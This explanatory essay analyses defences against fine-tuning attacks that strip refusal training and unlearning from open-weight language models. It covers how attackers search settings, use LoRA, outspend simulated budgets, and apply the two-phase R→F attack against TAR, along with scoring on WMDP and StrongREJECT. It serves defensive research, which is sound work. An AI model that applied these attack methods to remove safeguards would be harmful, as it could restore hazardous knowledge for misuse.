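# Attack-specific patches and generalised robustness in defences against fine-tuning attacks

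## Fine-tuning attacks, and two kinds of defence against them

In a fine-tuning attack, someone further trains a released language model to remove its safeguards or restore knowledge that the safeguards suppressed. The attacker needs only a copy of the model and some computing time. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences in the past few years. Many hold against the attacks their designers simulated, but it is much less clear how many also hold against attacks that nobody simulated.

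### Weights, training steps and safeguards

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. At each training step a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes that change:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

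The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The line above is the simplest optimiser; popular ones such as Adam adjust the step for each weight using a running record of earlier gradients. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, usually with far less data than the original training.

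A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Such releases usually leave out the training data and code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*), but an attacker doesn't need either.

Fine-tuning attacks target two kinds of safeguard. The more common kind is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests. The other kind, usually called unlearning, suppresses hazardous knowledge so that the model cannot give a useful answer even if it complies. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning on the grounds that a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) can get around refusal training, but a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks. They were mainly considering models that a company runs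 on its own servers.

In a downloaded model, both safeguards exist only as patterns in the weights, which the attacker can change. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which a few steps of fine-tuning removed either one. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken refusals by accident. Filters that scan prompts and answers from outside the model don't help, because whoever runs the model can switch them off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out.

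### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

An attacker can train every weight, which is full-parameter fine-tuning, or only a small added or selected set of them, which is parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). The commonest PEFT method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

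If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the correction. A starts as random numbers and B as zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the model exactly as released.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% of that. Training fewer weights also takes less memory, because optimisers such as Adam store extra numbers for every weight they train. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues report a drop from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the attacker can add the correction to W to get a model of the same size and speed as the original.

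Full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA move the weights differently, which matters to a defender. With the plain optimiser, the first full-parameter step changes W by −ηG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The first LoRA step changes it by −η(α/r)²GAᵀA. The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of G that lies along r random directions, and (α/r)² rescales it. The algebra alone doesn't show whether a model trained to withstand full-parameter steps will also withstand LoRA steps. The effects of the settings also overlap. Hu and colleagues note that under Adam, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, and that LoRA comes closer to full fine-tuning as r grows.

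### What the attacker has, and wants

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the defender moves only once, by fixing the weights and releasing them. The attacker can then inspect the weights and choose the data, training objective, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps.

The attacker has a limited budget for fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable budget, and they exclude attackers willing to spend a sizeable share of the original training cost, who could train an unprotected model from scratch instead. The budget should also include trial runs, because someone with the weights on their own machine can try forty combinations of settings and keep the one model that worked.

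The budget that matters when planning a defence is that of the most capable attacker willing to share a modified model, rather than that of the typical attacker. Tse and colleagues sort users into four tiers, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools up to groups with a developer's resources, and observe that the interaction between tiers matters more than any tier alone. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download.

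Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defence can at best make the attack laborious. They estimate that even an attack that takes thousands of steps may need only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining harmful training data would slow anyone down.

The attacker also needs the fine-tuned model to be useful. If it agrees to every request but answers in gibberish, the attack has failed, so researchers have to measure capability as well as harm.

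### How researchers score an attack

The post-attack score is the model's score, after an attack, on a test of harmful behaviour or hazardous knowledge. Lower means a better defence.

The usual test for suppressed knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Li and colleagues, who built it, report 4,157 questions, but Tamirisa and colleagues report 3,668. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to the dangerous kind, so the test can be public. Guessing scores 25%, so a model whose knowledge is thoroughly suppressed should score near that, not near zero. A low score suggests that the model lacks knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

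If a model's score rebounds after an attack, it could mean that the attacker retaught the model the material or that the model never lost it. The attacker's data helps to tell these apart. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. So few unrelated examples can't have taught a model a subject like virology, so the knowledge must still have been there.

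For refusals, the test that comes up most is StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, and a separate language model grades each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is either 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, and an answer rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.625. Souly and colleagues designed the score this way because many earlier tests counted any answer short of an outright refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it had no useful content.

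The usual measures of general ability are MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing models against such attacks, look for the most harmful model an attack can produce without losing more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. StrongREJECT alone doesn't reliably rule out broken models, though they ought to give vague answers and score low on it. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the MMLU-Pro condition, some of the resulting models looked very harmful on StrongREJECT although their abilities had collapsed.

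Defences need the same check. As Tamirisa and colleagues remark, a developer could get excellent resistance to fine-tuning by overwriting the weights with noise.

### Patches and generalised robustness

Defenders simulate a short list of attacks while building a defence, and researchers later test it against another short list. The attacks within an attacker's budget are far too numerous to list, since every combination of data, method, optimiser, learning rate and length of training counts as a separate attack.

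A patch is a change to a defence that targets one known attack, usually by adding that attack to those simulated during training. Suppose a developer simulates only full-parameter attacks, and an attack using LoRA then breaks the model. The developer adds LoRA to the simulated attacks and trains the model again. The patch has worked if the post-attack score under LoRA is lower than before.

A defence has generalised robustness if the post-attack score stays low for every attack that an attacker has the resources to run, including attacks the defenders didn't use to build or tune the defence. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the relevant score is the highest across all these attacks, and the average can mislead.

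Nobody can run every attack within an attacker's budget, so the evidence has to come from a sample of test attacks. A held-out attack is one that the defender used only for testing. Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a defence that trains a model to stay safe after simulated attacks. They tested it with up to 26 attacks, many of them absent from training, but they had added some after those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. Those attacks helped to shape the defence, so resisting them is weaker evidence that TAR would resist attacks its developers have never seen.

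Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, also ask whether a family of defences, which they tested mostly on image models, prevents harmful adaptation or only the procedure that the defender anticipated. They distinguish three ways a real attacker can differ from the simulated one: using different data, training with different settings, or altering the released weights before training starts.

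The difference between an attack-specific patch and generalised robustness is one of degree. A defence trained at one learning rate that still works at double that rate has generalised slightly, and if it also survives an unfamiliar optimiser, it has generalised further. Grouping attacks into families by a main feature, such as the fine-tuning method, learning rate, optimiser or data, helps in judging how far outside its training families a defence still works. Combining many patches might also produce broader robustness. Casper and colleagues observe that existing defences of this type each train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against a more diverse set might produce resistance that generalises better. They also acknowledge that post-training methods may have fundamental limits.

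Generalisation is only one of the things a defence needs. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set four conditions for calling a model "immunized":

- Resistance. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and the highest value that is acceptable. Resistance is strong if harmfulness never passes that value, however long the attacker trains. It is weak if harmfulness does pass it eventually, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford.
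- Stability. On harmless tasks the model performs about as well as it did before the defence.
- Generalisation. A defence built with one set of harmful examples also resists training on different ones. These may come from the same domain, or from another, as when the defender works with toxic text and the attacker with harmful questions and answers.
- Trainability. People can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. This condition is optional, though without it plenty of well-meaning users would have a reason to undo the defence.

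Generalisation in this list concerns the attacker's data, so it is narrower than generalised robustness. A model could satisfy it and still be vulnerable to fine-tuning with LoRA. Rosati and colleagues cover learning rates under resistance rather than generalisation, and recommend testing rates from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it.

Weak resistance is also the realistic aim for most methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a defence called BECON and tests whether the defended model resists harmful fine-tuning while staying useful and trainable. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, with a clear trade-off between resistance and overall performance.

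### Hosted models and released weights

The limits of an attack-specific patch matter more or less depending on who holds the model's weights. When a company offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads data, and the company runs the training and keeps the weights on its own machines. Attackers do get past such services, for instance with training data crafted to evade the company's moderation. But the company can then change what data it accepts or withdraw the model, and the fix applies to every customer at once. Patching known attacks is therefore a reasonable strategy in this setting, as it is in ordinary software security.

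Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer replace every copy. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when they wrote. A developer can publish a better-defended version of an open model, but as Tse and colleagues note, updates reach only the people who choose to adopt them, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old copy. A patch can therefore protect later models, but the defences in a model that has already been released had to cover undiscovered attacks from the day of release.

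How a model is released also limits the choice of defence. Hossain and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defence: those that developers build into a model before release, those that intervene during fine-tuning, and those that repair the model afterwards. Developers can't apply the last two to downloaded weights, because the attacker controls the fine-tuning and what happens to the model afterwards.

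Developers can reduce the problem by releasing a model in stages, since patches still work while the weights are private. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners examined GLM-5.3 first, then access widened, and the full weights came out only after safety evaluations were complete. Developers can also assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what an attacker would get. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The result still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records the conclusion that even the maliciously tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either domain. Such a result is a reason to release a model even if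 its safeguards may not last, but this reasoning no longer applies once a model stripped of its safeguards would cross the threshold.

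## Why stopping the known attacks does not bound the worst one

A defence like TAR lowers the average harm over a list of simulated attacks, but an attacker will use the most harmful attack they can carry out. The average harm can be very low even when the defence fails badly against that attack.

### An average and a maximum

Tamirisa and colleagues state TAR's training goal as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

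λ₁ × (mean of L(a(θ)) over the simulated attacks a) + λ₂ × R(θ)

a(θ) denotes the weights after attack a. The loss L is low when the attacked model is still safe, and R is low when the model has kept its ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between L and R. Each training step draws some simulated attacks, runs them on the current weights and averages the results.

The attacker has to take θ as it is, but can choose a. Their goal is

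maximum of H(a(θ)) over every attack a within budget

where H is a harm score such as accuracy on WMDP.

The first formula has a mean where the second has a maximum, and it covers a short list of attacks where the second covers everything the attacker can afford. (L is also only a stand-in for H, since a training loss and a test score are different things.)

The mean score across attacks can look safe even when some attacks succeed. Suppose a tester runs 26 attacks on a defended model. After 24 of them the model scores 25% on WMDP, no better than guessing, and the other 2 restore it to 70%. The mean is (24 × 25 + 2 × 70) / 26 = 28.5%, which looks like a nearly perfect defence. However, an attacker would keep a model that scores 70%, which is the worst case.

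A low mean puts only a very loose ceiling on the maximum. If no score falls below 25%, a mean of 28.5% over 26 attacks leaves a total of about 90 percentage points above that floor, and a single attack could account for all of them. The ceiling is then about 115%, so the mean does not rule out even a score of 100%. The ceiling also applies only to the 26 attacks in the sample.

The same ambiguity arises with real results. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR averaged 35.2% on the biology questions after 26 attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. That average could come from a model that recovers a little knowledge under every attack, or from one that recovers everything under 5 attacks and nothing under the other 21, which would average about 34%. A reader needs the score for each attack to tell these apart. Tamirisa and colleagues also published those scores, and nearly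 all of them were close to chance.

Averaging also matters during training, because gains on many attacks can outweigh losses on a few. A change to the weights that lowers the harm by 2 points under each of 24 attacks, and raises it by 20 points under each of the other 2, still lowers the mean. A developer could avoid this by training on the worst simulated attack instead of the average, but it would still be the worst only among the few attacks the developer chose to simulate.

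### Trying many settings

Attackers don't need any special insight to find the attack that works, because they can search. Suppose each combination of settings has a 5% chance of breaking the defence, independently of the others. The chance that 40 tries all fail is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

With fourteen tries, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A failed try uses up only some computing time, because the attacker still has the original weights and can start again.

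The same arithmetic applies to the people testing the defence. If they run 26 attacks, each with an independent 5% chance of success, there is about a 26% chance that all of them fail, so a defence that one setting in twenty would break could still pass every test.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Apart from the effect of random seeds, a given setting either breaks a given model or it doesn't, and the 5% reflects the attacker's uncertainty before trying it. Two runs with neighbouring learning rates will usually succeed or fail together, so the second adds little. If all 40 settings succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 5% however many the attacker tries. In an intermediate case, the 40 settings might fall into eight independent groups of five, with each group succeeding or failing as a whole. The attacker then has only eight independent chances, and the probability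 of success is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Attackers and testers should therefore vary the settings that matter most, such as the fine-tuning method, instead of making small adjustments to one attack.

The correlation can also be negative. If closing one weakness tends to open another, failures on some settings make success on others more likely. Suppose that exactly one of 20 settings works and each is equally likely to be it. Trying all 20 then guarantees a success, whereas 20 independent tries with a 5% chance each would produce at least one success only 64% of the time.

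### The defender commits first

The order of moves would favour the attacker even if there were only two attacks. Imagine a developer with two candidate versions of a model. Version 1 stays at 25% under full-parameter fine-tuning but rises to 70% under LoRA, and Version 2 does the reverse. If the developer could see the attack coming and then pick a version, the score would always be 25%. With released weights the developer has to pick first, and the attacker, who can examine the released version, gets 70% either way. In general,

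min over θ of (max over a of H(a(θ))) ≥ max over a of (min over θ of H(a(θ)))

The left side is the harm when the defender commits first, and the right side is the harm when the attacker does. A test that fixes the attack in advance and lets the developer tune the defence to it measures something closer to the right side.

Simulating longer or stronger attacks doesn't bound the worst one either. Zloczower and colleagues reject this approach because the attacker sets the training budget after seeing the release and can always exceed what the developer simulated. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker. Some protect the model against weight or activation changes up to a certain size, and others against a short simulated attack. Others scramble the internal features that encode harmful content when the defence is applied, or link harmful behaviour to ordinary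 abilities so that training on one damages the other. Nothing holds attackers to these limits after release, and most of the protection wore away when Zloczower and colleagues tested longer attacks.

After the developer releases a patched version, an attacker can still download it and choose an attack to suit it. The developer has learned only how the new version does against the attack that broke the old one.

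### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers spent years on a similar problem in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would see no important difference. To make one, the attacker computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel and repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The main defence is adversarial training, which makes adversarial examples against the current model at each step and trains the model to classify them correctly. TAR borrows this idea and replaces the altered images with simulated fine-tuning.

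In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers had set on the attacker. All seven defences made the gradient useless to the attacker, for instance by adding a step that has no gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient, the usual attack worked again.

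One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training against an attack they had designed for the purpose, and reported 80% accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, then cut it to 30% with their own attack. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so training against the weaker attack had produced a worse model overall. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran one, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

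Athalye and colleagues recommended adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developer changes the defence, the attack has to account for the new version. Researchers largely took the advice, and by 2020 nearly all newly published defences included some adaptive test, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then got past all thirteen of the better-tested defences they examined, using only techniques that were already well known.

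Tramèr and colleagues found that developers had often tested a defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, so a developer could not have found the weaknesses by running a standard list of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues added that the underlying techniques might still have some merit, and that they were criticising the evidence that the defences were robust.

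Adversarial training was one of the two defences whose claimed robustness Athalye and colleagues could not reduce. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. But the claim covered only one type of alteration, in which no pixel may change by more than a small amount (an L∞ limit). Other types include small rotations and shifts, and changes under an L1 limit, which caps the total change across all pixels but allows large changes to a few of them.

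In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) measured how well models withstand an attacker who can switch between types of attack. Their CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy on those attacks. Its accuracy averaged over L∞ and L1 attacks was 44.9%, and it fell to 16.4% when the attacker could pick the more damaging of the two for each image.

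They also trained models on both types, once by averaging over the attacks and once by using the strongest attack for each image. Worst-case accuracy rose to 59.4% with averaging and 61.1% with the strongest attack, so including both types in training mattered much more than the choice between these two methods. Both results were still below the maximum of 66.2% that separate models for each type would allow. Accuracy also fell when the attacker combined types in a way that training had not covered. A model trained against L∞ changes and against rotations and shifts scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one or the other, but 56.0% when the attacker could apply weaker versions of both to the same image.

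Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in a simple artificial task no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. The classifier must guess a label from one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many weak ones, each only slightly correlated with it. An L∞ attack, which makes a small change to every feature, can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An L1 attack can instead make one large change that reverses the strong feature, though it can't reverse the weak ones taken together. One of the attacks therefore succeeds whichever features the classifier relies on, and the classifier's average error over the two is at least one half, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are far more complicated, so the proof shows that such a conflict is possible but not how common it is.

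Conflicts of this kind also appeared in practice, in larger experiments. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested models trained on full-size photographs against 32 attacks of five types. Training against strong elastic attacks, which warp the image, generally improved accuracy against those attacks but reduced it against all four other types.

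A follow-up by the same group, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), held six attacks out of training, including simulated fog and snow. It scored each model relative to models trained specifically against the attack being tested, with 100 meaning equal performance. Making L∞ training four times stronger raised the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the mean over the six held-out attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. Anyone who tested only with L∞ attacks would have concluded that the model was becoming more robust.

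Later work has made progress on parts of the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) presents another way to train against several types of attack at once, and points out that Tramèr and Boneh's scores might drop further if the attacks restarted from several random points. The model in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) takes an assumed attack strength as an input, and reportedly copes better than models trained at a single strength when that assumption is wrong. This helps against attacks of unknown strength, which are an easier problem than attacks of unknown type. There seems to have been little progress on unknown types. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but notes that the protection doesn't carry over from one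 kind of attacker to another.

### When blocking one attack blocks others

Many attacks may work by the same mechanism, although they have been treated as separate so far. If they do, a defence that blocks the mechanism blocks them all, including those that nobody has tried.

Suppose the developer in the invented example patches one of the two attacks that reached 70%. If the two have nothing in common, the mean falls from 28.5% to 26.7% and the worst case stays at 70%. If both depend on the same weakness, the patch may bring both down to 25%, which would also lower the worst case among the tested attacks. The formulas do not determine which will happen.

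The image experiments contain good evidence both for and against this kind of transfer. In Kang and colleagues' study with fog and snow, training against L2 attacks (which limit the overall size of the change) raised the mean score on the six held-out attacks from 14.0 to 50.7. The gains extended to elastic warping and snow, which look nothing like L2 changes, but not to fog. Adding L∞ attacks to the training raised the mean only to 50.9 and doubled the computation required. Even then, the model was only about half as robust as the specialists.

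Tramèr and Boneh found correlated outcomes too. Their best CIFAR-10 model for L∞ and L1 attacks averaged 64.1% accuracy across the two types, and its worst-case accuracy was 61.1%. If resisting one type had been independent of resisting the other, the worst-case accuracy would have been at most about 41%. For most images, the model withstood either both types or neither. But this model was trained on both types, and the model trained only on L∞ attacks had a worst-case accuracy more than 50 points below its accuracy on L∞ attacks.

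There are reasons to expect robustness to transfer more between fine-tuning attacks than between image attacks. Fine-tuning attacks all start from the same released weights and mostly try to lower the same sort of loss. If a developer had really removed some knowledge from a model, no choice of optimiser or learning rate would bring it back, and the attacker would have to supply it again as training data. The two fields also judge defences differently. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence against image attacks gains nothing by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one, but a defence against fine-tuning can legitimately aim to make attacks too expensive, so proofs about slowing an attacker's training could cover many attacks at once.

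But a defence may also work by exploiting something particular to the simulated attacks, such as the size of their steps or the path they take through the first few dozen updates. An attack that takes different steps would then avoid it. TAR's results could support either reading, so how far a patch transfers has to be tested. TAR kept scores near chance under nearly all of the 26 test attacks, many of which were not used in training, so much of the protection transferred. But Tamirisa and colleagues report that the protection varied under PEFT and some unfamiliar learning rates, which they attribute to the choice of attacks sampled during training.

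## What a targeted patch achieved in TAR

While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found a fine-tuning attack that broke earlier versions of it. They added a short form of this attack to those simulated during training, and an appendix to their paper compares models trained with and without it. The patch made the targeted attack much less effective and, on average, also weakened the other attacks they tested.

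### The attack and the patch

The attack, which Tamirisa and colleagues label R→F, has two phases, the first on harmless text and the second on text about the hazardous subject. R stands for the "retain" set, which covers knowledge the model should keep, and F for the "forget" set, which covers knowledge the defence suppresses.

Training for the biology version of TAR used six simulated attacks, each with 64 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning. The attacks combine three choices of training data with two learning rates, and two of the six are R→F attacks. The simulated R→F attacks start with harmless text and switch to hazardous text at a random point, on average two-thirds of the way through, so a typical run has about 43 harmless steps and then 21 hazardous ones. The patch was a small change because it only added to the list of attacks and left the training procedure the same.

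After an R→F attack, the model scored 58.7% on WMDP's biology questions without the patch and 29.7%, close to chance, with it. The patch lowered the mean score over all 26 test attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. It removed about 86% of the above-chance accuracy that R→F had recovered, and about half of what the average attack had recovered.

The figures have changed between versions of the paper. Tamirisa and colleagues posted the first version in August 2024 and the fourth, which is the current one, in February 2025. An earlier version used 28 test attacks and showed a larger effect. The last row of this table is calculated from the other two, as explained below.

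| | Earlier version, 28 attacks | Current version, 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Score after R→F, without and with the patch | 63.9% → 24.7% | 58.7% → 29.7% |
| Mean score over all attacks | 50.2% → 31.3% | 44.9% → 35.2% |
| Average fall for attacks other than R→F | about 17 points | about 8 points |

Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledge that in early tests the order of the attacker's data overlapped with the order used in training. Such overlap can make a defence look stronger than it is, so the later, smaller figures are safer to rely on, although both sets of figures show an effect in the same direction.

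### How much of the gain reached other attacks

The fall in the mean could have come entirely from the patched attack, and some arithmetic can check whether it did. A drop of 9.7 points in a mean over 26 attacks is a total reduction of

26 × (44.9 − 35.2) ≈ 252 points

Two of the 26 are R→F attacks, one at each of two learning rates. If both fell by 29 points, they account for 58 of the 252. The other 24 attacks share the remaining 194, so on average each fell by

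(252 − 58) / 24 ≈ 8 points

That lowers their mean from about 43.8% to 35.7%. More than three-quarters of the total reduction therefore came from attacks the patch did not target, so the patch partly generalised.

This calculation assumes that Tamirisa and colleagues ran the same 26 attacks on both models and gave each attack equal weight. It also assumes that the scores for the two R→F attacks fell by the same amount, although the published score seems to be for the lower learning rate only. This last assumption has little effect on the result. The scores for the remaining 24 attacks would have fallen by 9.3 points on average if the other R→F score had not changed, and by 7.4 points if it had fallen from the undefended model's 70.5% to chance.

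But the mean doesn't show how evenly the gain was spread across attacks, and some attacks may have become more effective. Checking this would require the unpatched model's score for each attack, but Tamirisa and colleagues give only its mean and its R→F score.

The attacks that benefited were probably similar to the simulated ones, because most of the attacks tested were. Of the 28 biology attacks in the earlier version, 20 train on the same dataset, which TAR's simulated attacks also used. These 20 differ in their optimiser, learning rate, schedule or batch size (the number of examples per step), and in whether they use LoRA. Only four of the 28 train on hazardous text that was entirely new to the defence, and only two use LoRA. An average over these attacks therefore mostly measures transfer between similar full-parameter attacks.

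The patched model is the published version of TAR, so its mean of 35.2% matches the paper's headline result. TAR's weakness to some PEFT attacks therefore remained after the patch. An attacker who found R→F blocked could switch to LoRA, so the worst score on the list must have improved much less than the mean, if it improved at all.

Still, training against R→F did more than close one gap. In the earlier version, a model with only TAR's initial safeguard (which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random vectors) and no training against simulated attacks had a mean post-attack score of 59.4%. Training against simulated attacks other than R→F lowered this to 50.2%, and including R→F lowered it to 31.3%. About two-thirds of the benefit of simulating attacks therefore depended on including R→F.

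One possible explanation is that the switch comes at a random moment, so the hazardous phase starts from different weights each time and the model learns to resist from many starting points instead of one. This would fit Casper and colleagues' suggestion about training against more diverse attacks. Alternatively, the model trained without R→F may have been a poor run. Tamirisa and colleagues report a single score for each model, with no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

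### What a single patch leaves open

This experiment does not show how the patch affected the model's general ability. The table's caption mentions pre-attack scores, but the table contains only post-attack scores. This is a serious gap, because TAR's developers can increase resistance at the expense of general ability even without a new attack. In the earlier version, they raised λ₁, the constant that sets how heavily training weighs resistance, from 1 to 4. This improved resistance by 9.5 points, lowering the mean post-attack score from 40.8% to 31.3%, but it also reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by 7.6 points, from 62.5% to 54.9%. The patch in the current version improved resistance by 9.7 points. If it did so without reducing general ability, it was a real improvement, but if it lowered MMLU accuracy by another seven or eight points, the developers might have done as well by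 raising λ₁.

It is also unclear how closely the test attack resembled the simulated one. The label R→F implies harmless text followed by hazardous text, which matches the description of training. The test attack has the same label but is described as starting with hazardous text. If that description is right, the fall from 58.7% to 29.7% is a case of generalisation from one order to the reverse. If the label is right, Tamirisa and colleagues tested the attack they had trained against, only for longer (1,000 steps instead of 64 in the earlier version).

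*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a rival defence called PATCHER, which despite its name does not patch individual attacks. It reports that attacks on TAR succeeded 87.7% of the time with harmless data first and 74.8% with harmful data first, which suggests that the two orders are different attacks. These figures can't be compared with the WMDP scores because they measure compliance with harmful requests rather than suppressed knowledge, and because they come from a competitor's own run of TAR.

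The current version also numbers the R→F attacks inconsistently, as 7 and 8 in one place and 8 and 9 in another, so readers can't be sure which individual scores belong to them.

The experiment tested one patch on one 8-billion-parameter model for one hazardous subject. The patch changed the attacker's data but not the fine-tuning method. Tamirisa and colleagues did not try adding LoRA or a new learning rate to the biology attacks, although these changes are the most relevant to TAR's remaining weaknesses. The method doesn't rule out a LoRA patch, because TAR treats any attack as a change added to the weights, and a LoRA correction is such a change. Other researchers have since trained defences on generated LoRA attacks. But the R→F result can't show whether a LoRA patch would work in TAR, or whether it would weaken the resistance to full-parameter attacks.

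### The case for patching

Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could easily fix TAR's weakness to PEFT, since patching R→F showed that targeted patching is possible. This is a reasonable guess, because R→F was a strong attack when they found it, and adding two entries to the list of simulated attacks brought its score down to near chance. If each new weakness were as easy to fix, and each patch also took 8 points off the other attacks' scores, a few rounds of patching could produce a very robust model.

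Adding attacks to TAR's training means either training for longer or training less against each attack. TAR runs a fresh 64-step simulated attack before every update to the defence. The biology model in the earlier version received 750 updates, which required 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning on eight high-end GPUs. With six attacks drawn equally often, each appears in about 125 updates. Adding two LoRA attacks without lengthening the training would cut this to about 94. To keep it at 125, the developer would need 1,000 updates, a third more than before, and would have to extend the training again for the next family of attacks.

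This dilution evidently did little harm for R→F, since the mean over the other attacks improved. It could matter more as more attacks are added, or if the new ones have less in common with the old ones. Tamirisa and colleagues say the amount of computation TAR needs is an obstacle to using it on larger models.

Methods that need less compute may ease the problem. PATCHER simulates a long attack once, records the total change to the weights, and then trains the model over many updates to stay safe when that change is added. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* includes a proof that, under certain smoothness assumptions, reusing the recorded change adds only a small error, which grows with the number of reuses but is proportional to the square of the learning rate. The large amount of compute needed for each added attack may thus be a feature of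 TAR more than of patching in general, though a defence would still have to cover the same number of attack families.

Patches can also be worth having even if attackers eventually get through. Tamirisa and colleagues say that resistance to fine-tuning raises an attacker's initial costs and that attackers can eventually circumvent it. Whether a particular patch raises those costs depends on the next-best attack. If LoRA already works, an attacker blocked from using R→F wastes one run and the time it takes to change a setting. If every easy attack fails, the attacker has to run longer ones, find better data or give up.

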